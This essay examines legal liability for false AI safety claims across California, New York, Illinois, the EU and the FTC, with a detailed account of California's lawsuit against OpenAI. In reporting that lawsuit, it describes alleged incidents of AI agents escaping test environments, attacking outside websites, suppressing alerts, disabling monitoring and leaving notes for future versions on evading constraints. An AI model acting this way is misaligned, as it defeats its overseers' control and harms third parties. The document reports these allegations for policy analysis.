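A safety label deserves less trust when companies can try several reviewers and publish only a pass, but readers rarely see the rules on this. Suppose that half of all systems are unsafe and that a reviewer passes 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. If each company gets one review, about 18% of the systems with a published pass are unsafe. If each can try three independent reviewers and publish only a pass, nearly all the safe systems and 48.8% of the unsafe ones get a pass, so about 33% of the systems with a published pass are unsafe.

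To find out whether readers can make such distinctions, researchers would need to vary the system's quality as well as the label. They could ask people to use a chatbot that is sometimes wrong, show half the people a label, and record how often each group follows good and bad advice. If the label made people 20 percentage points more likely to follow both, it would have made them more trusting without making them better at judging the chatbot. The researchers could also compare a card the company filled in itself, an outside certificate, and a certificate that gives the number of reviews the company commissioned and how many it passed. If readers trusted all three equally, regulators would have a strong reason to set minimum conditions for using a label, since disclosing how a company obtained the label would not be enough to protect users.

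## Who answers in law for a false safety claim

A regulator needs legal authority to set conditions for safety labels, and the laws on advanced AI cover only some claims. They forbid certain false statements about catastrophic risk and require large developers to publish documents that others can check. The company is nearly always the responsible party, and outsiders usually depend on a public official to enforce the law. No developer of the most advanced models seems to have paid a penalty under these laws yet.

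### What developers must publish

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Every developer the law covers must also publish a transparency report with each new model that gives the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. They can redact trade secrets and security details if they keep the full text for five years and describe what kind of material they removed and why. Readers of METR's study of OpenAI's monitoring got no such description.

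SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. A false statement doesn't break the law if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Only large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for the fine.

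If a large developer wrote that its three outside reviewers had found no catastrophic risk, when one of them had warned of such a risk, managers who had read the warning would struggle to show good faith. SB 53 would probably not cover a false claim by the same company that its chatbot gave safe medical advice, because the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single large incident and bad advice usually harms people one at a time.

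New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. New York's Attorney General can sue over missing reports or false statements and seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

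Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits of developers. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the state's SB 315 requires these audits every year from 2028, along with frameworks and transparency reports, and sets rules on auditors' access and the publication of results. The coalition helped word the bill, so it isn't a neutral judge of the law. If developers may choose and pay their own auditors, as polluting plants in Gujarat once did, the audits could have the same weakness.

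### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act relies more on what companies tell the regulator than on what they tell the public. Since 2 August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for the European Commission's AI Office and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

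The Code of Practice describes one way to do this. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They also promise to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They publish summaries of these documents only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signing doesn't make a company immune, but the Commission considers the company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

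The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, though models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company can receive such a fine for giving the AI Office misleading information, but not for misleading the public alone. Consumer laws in the member states do cover misleading advertising. A developer that sends the AI Office an accurate report but publishes a much more favorable summary could therefore face more legal risk from a consumer authority than from the AI Office.

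The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send a "qualified alert" with the facts and its reasons, without waiting for the AI Office to ask. The Commission can then investigate, but it doesn't have to. Companies that build products on a model can lodge a formal complaint with the AI Office. A researcher who has found a false safety claim has no equivalent right, but could try to persuade a member of the panel to raise the issue.

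In the table, "unconfirmed" means the rule is not established.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | In force since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Audits from 2028 | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Main public documents | Framework and transparency reports | Framework and transparency reports | Framework, transparency reports and audit results | Summary of training data |
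| Outside check | None required | Oversight by a state office | Annual independent audit | AI Office can evaluate models; code signatories usually need outside evaluators |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Unconfirmed | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Unconfirmed | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

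### Who may call themselves a verifier

California Governor Newsom signed two laws in September 2026 on the organisations that check AI developers. SB 813 calls for the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. The Transparency Coalition describes the result as a state licensing process. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing law, which legislators may consider in early 2027.

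A place on the register would show that an auditor is competent only if the standards under SB 813 are demanding, and the working groups could make them very easy to meet. The rules on conflicts of interest will matter just as much, because verifiers still sign contracts with the companies they examine. The 200 or so researchers and evaluators who wrote in favour of such standards want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they also want companies to admit several evaluation groups and give them all the same access as the company's own safety staff. This would make it harder for a company to show its problems only to the group it considers friendliest.

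An early version of SB 813 would have let developers use a verifier's certificate for a model as a defence when someone sued over an injury or damaged property. Supporters saw this as a reason for companies to volunteer for checks. But people harmed by a badly certified model might have had nobody to sue, since the developer would have had its defence and the verifier might have owed them nothing. The Transparency Coalition's account of the final law mentions standards and procedures, but no such defence. Developers could still show a good audit to a court as evidence that they had been careful.

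Newsom also asked a group of experts to report back in November on whether California should require embedded evaluators at companies developing the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate audit. A definition would also help with the White House Accord, whose signatories promised outside audits without specifying what these should include.

### Whether Congress will act

The FRONTIER Act would write testing requirements into federal law, but it is still a bill. It has some support from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, backs it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote in September, Jefferson Public Radio reports. In mid-November, legislators were still debating whether to require independent security audits, according to Reuters.

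The state laws are also vulnerable to federal action. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* notes that President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state legislation on AI safety. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but the federal government can challenge them in court, and Congress could override them. Developers would benefit from one set of rules instead of several, but outsiders would lose if Congress replaced the state rules with only voluntary promises.

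### California's case against OpenAI

When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, it relied mainly on law much older than SB 53. It brought one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, but no separate claim under SB 53. Both claims are against OpenAI Group PBC, the company, and OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that can appoint and remove the company's directors. The state has proved none of its allegations so far, and it makes them "on information and belief", the usual wording for facts that a plaintiff doesn't know directly.

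The California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public in several ways:

- **Oversight.** OpenAI allegedly assured the public that it kept strict control over its experimental tests and watched them constantly. The state says that it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.
- **Monitoring.** OpenAI allegedly claimed to monitor its models robustly. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted article, reports the state's claim that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework calls for.
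- **Containment.** OpenAI allegedly described its test environments as strong enough to keep models from breaking out and causing damage. The state calls the environment flawed and exploitable.
- **Safeguards.** OpenAI allegedly told users that it applied suitable safeguards throughout development. According to the state, it deliberately left out or removed protections while it trained and tested its models.

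These are mostly the state's summaries, and the case will depend on OpenAI's exact words. For example, "we monitor every agent at all times" is a much stronger promise than "we monitor our agents."

Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that Bonta cites an October OpenAI report, which found that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This finding is strong evidence that the monitoring had gaps by then, but weaker evidence that OpenAI knew about them when it made the earlier assurances.

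The state also relies on OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) points out that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. It also notes that the Attorney General's press release calls the Hugging Face break-in one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", whereas the complaint counts losses of control and describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders. An agent that briefly leaves its test environment and touches nothing is much less serious than an attack, so the press release could easily mislead readers.

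### The legal grounds

The Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To prove that a practice is fraudulent, the Attorney General only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money.

This makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that words such as "secure" described how its tests were designed rather than how well they worked. A court would ask what a reasonable reader took such words to mean. OpenAI could answer that few ordinary customers read its technical reports, and that those who did also saw its warnings about the models.

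OpenAI might also argue that statements about its research are part of a public debate, which the American constitution protects more strongly than advertising. California's Supreme Court considered a similar argument in Kasky v. Nike in 2002 and held that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, which the state may police for accuracy. Nike later settled, so no court decided whether its statements were false. Safety claims are fairly similar to Nike's statements, because in both cases a company is telling customers about conduct they can't see for themselves.

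California could win its public nuisance claim even if a court found every one of OpenAI's statements accurate, because the claim doesn't depend on them. A public nuisance interferes with a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs any benefit to society. But the state may find it difficult to show enough harm to Californians, since Hugging Face is based in New York and another target was an Australian government health portal.

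### What California wants, and how OpenAI replies

California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations, remove the nuisance, and give up profits and return money it gained through unfair competition. The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be at most 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. But a court can also count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per communication. If a court found that OpenAI's two entities had each made 100,000 misleading communications, the maximum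 would be $500 million.

In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, a court order could matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, said that a judge could make OpenAI monitor its agents better (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Ho also expects that the exchange of evidence before a trial could produce a fuller account of what happened, though Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling first.

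OpenAI had made some concessions by the day of the lawsuit, when it signed its agreements with four outside evaluators. It could argue that these agreements and its stricter controls make a court order unnecessary. The state could reply that OpenAI can abandon voluntary measures at any time but would have to obey an order.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the state seemed to be singling out his company over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) confirms that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. His complaint about whom the state chose to sue is fair, but it is a poor defence against the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told people. It might also help the state argue that the break-in was foreseeable, because a company can't easily call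 a problem a surprise if the whole industry had already identified it. OpenAI may mean, though, that the other labs found the problem later.

Pusateri also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing incidents. In this framework, dated 16 September, OpenAI promises to lean towards transparency even when it is unsure how significant an incident is. That promise is hard to reconcile with the gap between 27 and more than 80, unless most of the unreported incidents were trivial or OpenAI had not finished reviewing them.

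The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI responded to the investigation. The Attorney General says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told Myrow that it had briefed the Attorney General's office several times, had not stonewalled, and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Both accounts could be true, because a company can brief investigators without giving them the documents they want. NPR reports a further allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

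Lawsuits like this could lead other developers to publish less. OpenAI described its failures in unusual detail, and the state is now quoting that description in court. This is a good reason for laws that require every developer to report incidents, since no company would then gain by disclosing less than its competitors. SB 53 requires reports only for the most serious incidents.

### How outsiders have tried to get regulators to act

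The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated this programming model as High risk for hacking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI didn't seem to have these safeguards in place before the release.

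OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". In its system card, OpenAI said it thought the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods.

SB 53's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements would help OpenAI if the dispute were about what it had told the public, but it doesn't clearly help a company that has failed to follow its own framework. A judge might still hesitate to fine OpenAI for choosing one of two possible readings of its framework, though that leniency gives companies a reason to write vaguely. The judge could instead decide that a company that writes an unclear rule has to bear the consequences. But no judge will consider the matter unless the Attorney General sues, and he doesn't seem to have announced any decision on the allegation.

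State officials have more power than watchdogs, but they too began with requests. In an August letter to OpenAI, State attorneys general (2026) wrote that the company had been on notice of the risks before the break-in. They cited press reports that one agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. In September, California Attorney General Bonta and colleagues from other states also urged Congress to regulate large AI models. Bonta's office invites anyone with information about AI incidents to submit it, which is probably the easiest route for a researcher who has evidence but no right to sue.

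California has financial reasons to be cautious about suing AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a state that depends on two companies for much of its growth is not ideal as the only enforcer.

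Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Four nonprofits did so in the week before California sued, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. Unlike the Attorney General, the nonprofits must show that the practices they object to caused them to lose money or property. They may be able to do so, because California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this condition if it had to divert staff and other resources to counter a harmful practice.

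The nonprofits' complaint uses the companies' warnings about AI as evidence against them. It cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that there is about a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and a filing to investors in which Anthropic doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Publicly admitting serious risks therefore gives a developer's opponents evidence, but it is still legally safer than denying those risks, which could lead to a claim of deception. It is safer because the nonprofits must also show that building a dangerous technology is an unfair or unlawful practice, a much more novel argument than that a company lied.

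Other states have focused on ChatGPT's users, and eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, which suggests that the states coordinated rather than reached the same view independently. Florida had already sued in June, alleging that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. These cases concern ordinary safety claims, which SB 53 doesn't cover, and courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

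### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal agency for consumer protection, is conducting an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers. Myrow warns that such inquiries can take years. Federal law forbids deceptive practices in general, so the FTC doesn't need a statute on AI. It expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so a company can break the rules by making an untested claim, even if nobody proves it false.

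The FTC has applied this rule to several smaller AI companies:

- **Evolv (2024)** sells AI scanners to schools. The FTC alleged that it had exaggerated how well they found weapons and ignored harmless objects. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.
- **IntelliVision (2024)** advertised face recognition free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that it lacked the evidence.
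- **Workado (2025)** advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing put the figure at 53%.

All three companies settled, so these cases show what the FTC is willing to challenge, but not what a court would decide. The claims were also measurable. "98% accurate" is easy to refute with a few thousand samples, but a claim that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a catastrophe might be impossible to refute before one happens. The FTC could still ask what evidence the company had when it made the claim.

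The penalties are also modest at first. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so a developer's first false safety claim could bring little more than legal costs and embarrassment. If the developer settles and later breaches the settlement order, the FTC can seek more than $50,000 for each breach.

### Who can be penalised

Company officers rarely face penalties for a safety claim. California's lawsuit named no officers, though it left room to add up to 100 more defendants. Florida's Attorney General, however, wants a court to hold Sam Altman personally liable for harm he allegedly caused through "reckless and willful conduct". PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

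Securities law offers a clearer route to liability. When an American company registers shares for sale to the public, its directors and the officers who sign the registration statement can be liable to investors for materially false claims in it. Anthropic filed an amended registration statement on 10 November, so these people face personal risks for its safety claims there that they might not face for the same words in a system card. An expert who agrees to be named in the statement can also be liable for the part they prepared. An AI evaluator that let a company use its report in this way would have a strong reason to recheck it.

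Regulators can take action against a certifier over a false label. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, had failed to carry out more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it promised, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. The FTC challenged what TRUSTe had said about its own work. Proving such a statement false is much easier than proving that a certified product is bad. EU law is stricter with the certifiers it calls notified bodies, which can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking their duties under the AI Act.

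Evaluators such as METR face less legal risk. California's Supreme Court decided in 1992 that an accounting firm that carries out a careless audit is generally liable only to its client and, in some cases, to people it intended to influence. A court might treat AI evaluators similarly, which would leave most readers of a careless report with no claim. Without that limit, many small nonprofits would probably stop publishing, because a lawsuit could ruin them. The Transparency Coalition hopes that auditors will also fear for their reputations, and points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. But a careless evaluator's reputation suffers only if its mistakes are discovered.

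| Who made or supported the claim | Possible penalty | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fines under state or EU law; court orders; lawsuits | A regulator usually has to act, and SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk |
| Officer or director | Liability to investors; possibly state penalties, as Florida seeks | Courts have not yet ruled on Florida's attempt |
| Certifier | FTC action over false claims about its checks; EU fines for notified bodies | A careful certifier isn't liable just because the product fails |
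| Evaluator | Loss of a contract or of registration; liability to some readers | Most readers have no claim |
| Company that signs a pledge | FTC action if it falsely advertises that it keeps the pledge | Breaking a voluntary promise isn't in itself illegal |
| Individual who signs a consensus statement | None | The statement is an opinion |
| Government or expert panel that publishes a report | Usually none | Readers can only criticise it |

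The distinction between making a pledge and claiming to have kept it could affect whether the FTC can act against companies that sign the White House Accord. The FTC has often acted against companies that claimed to take part in voluntary privacy programmes when they had never finished joining or had let their membership lapse. By the same reasoning, it could act against a company that told customers an independent auditor had checked its controls, as the Accord requires, when none had. It would find it much harder to act against a company that signed the Accord and then said nothing more about it.

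Nobody should face a fine for signing a letter that turns out to be wrong, because experts would then stop giving honest warnings or reassurances. But if a company advertised that "1,000 experts agree our model is safe" when the experts had signed a letter saying only that safety matters, the FTC or a state could treat this as a false claim by the company, even though the experts had done nothing wrong.
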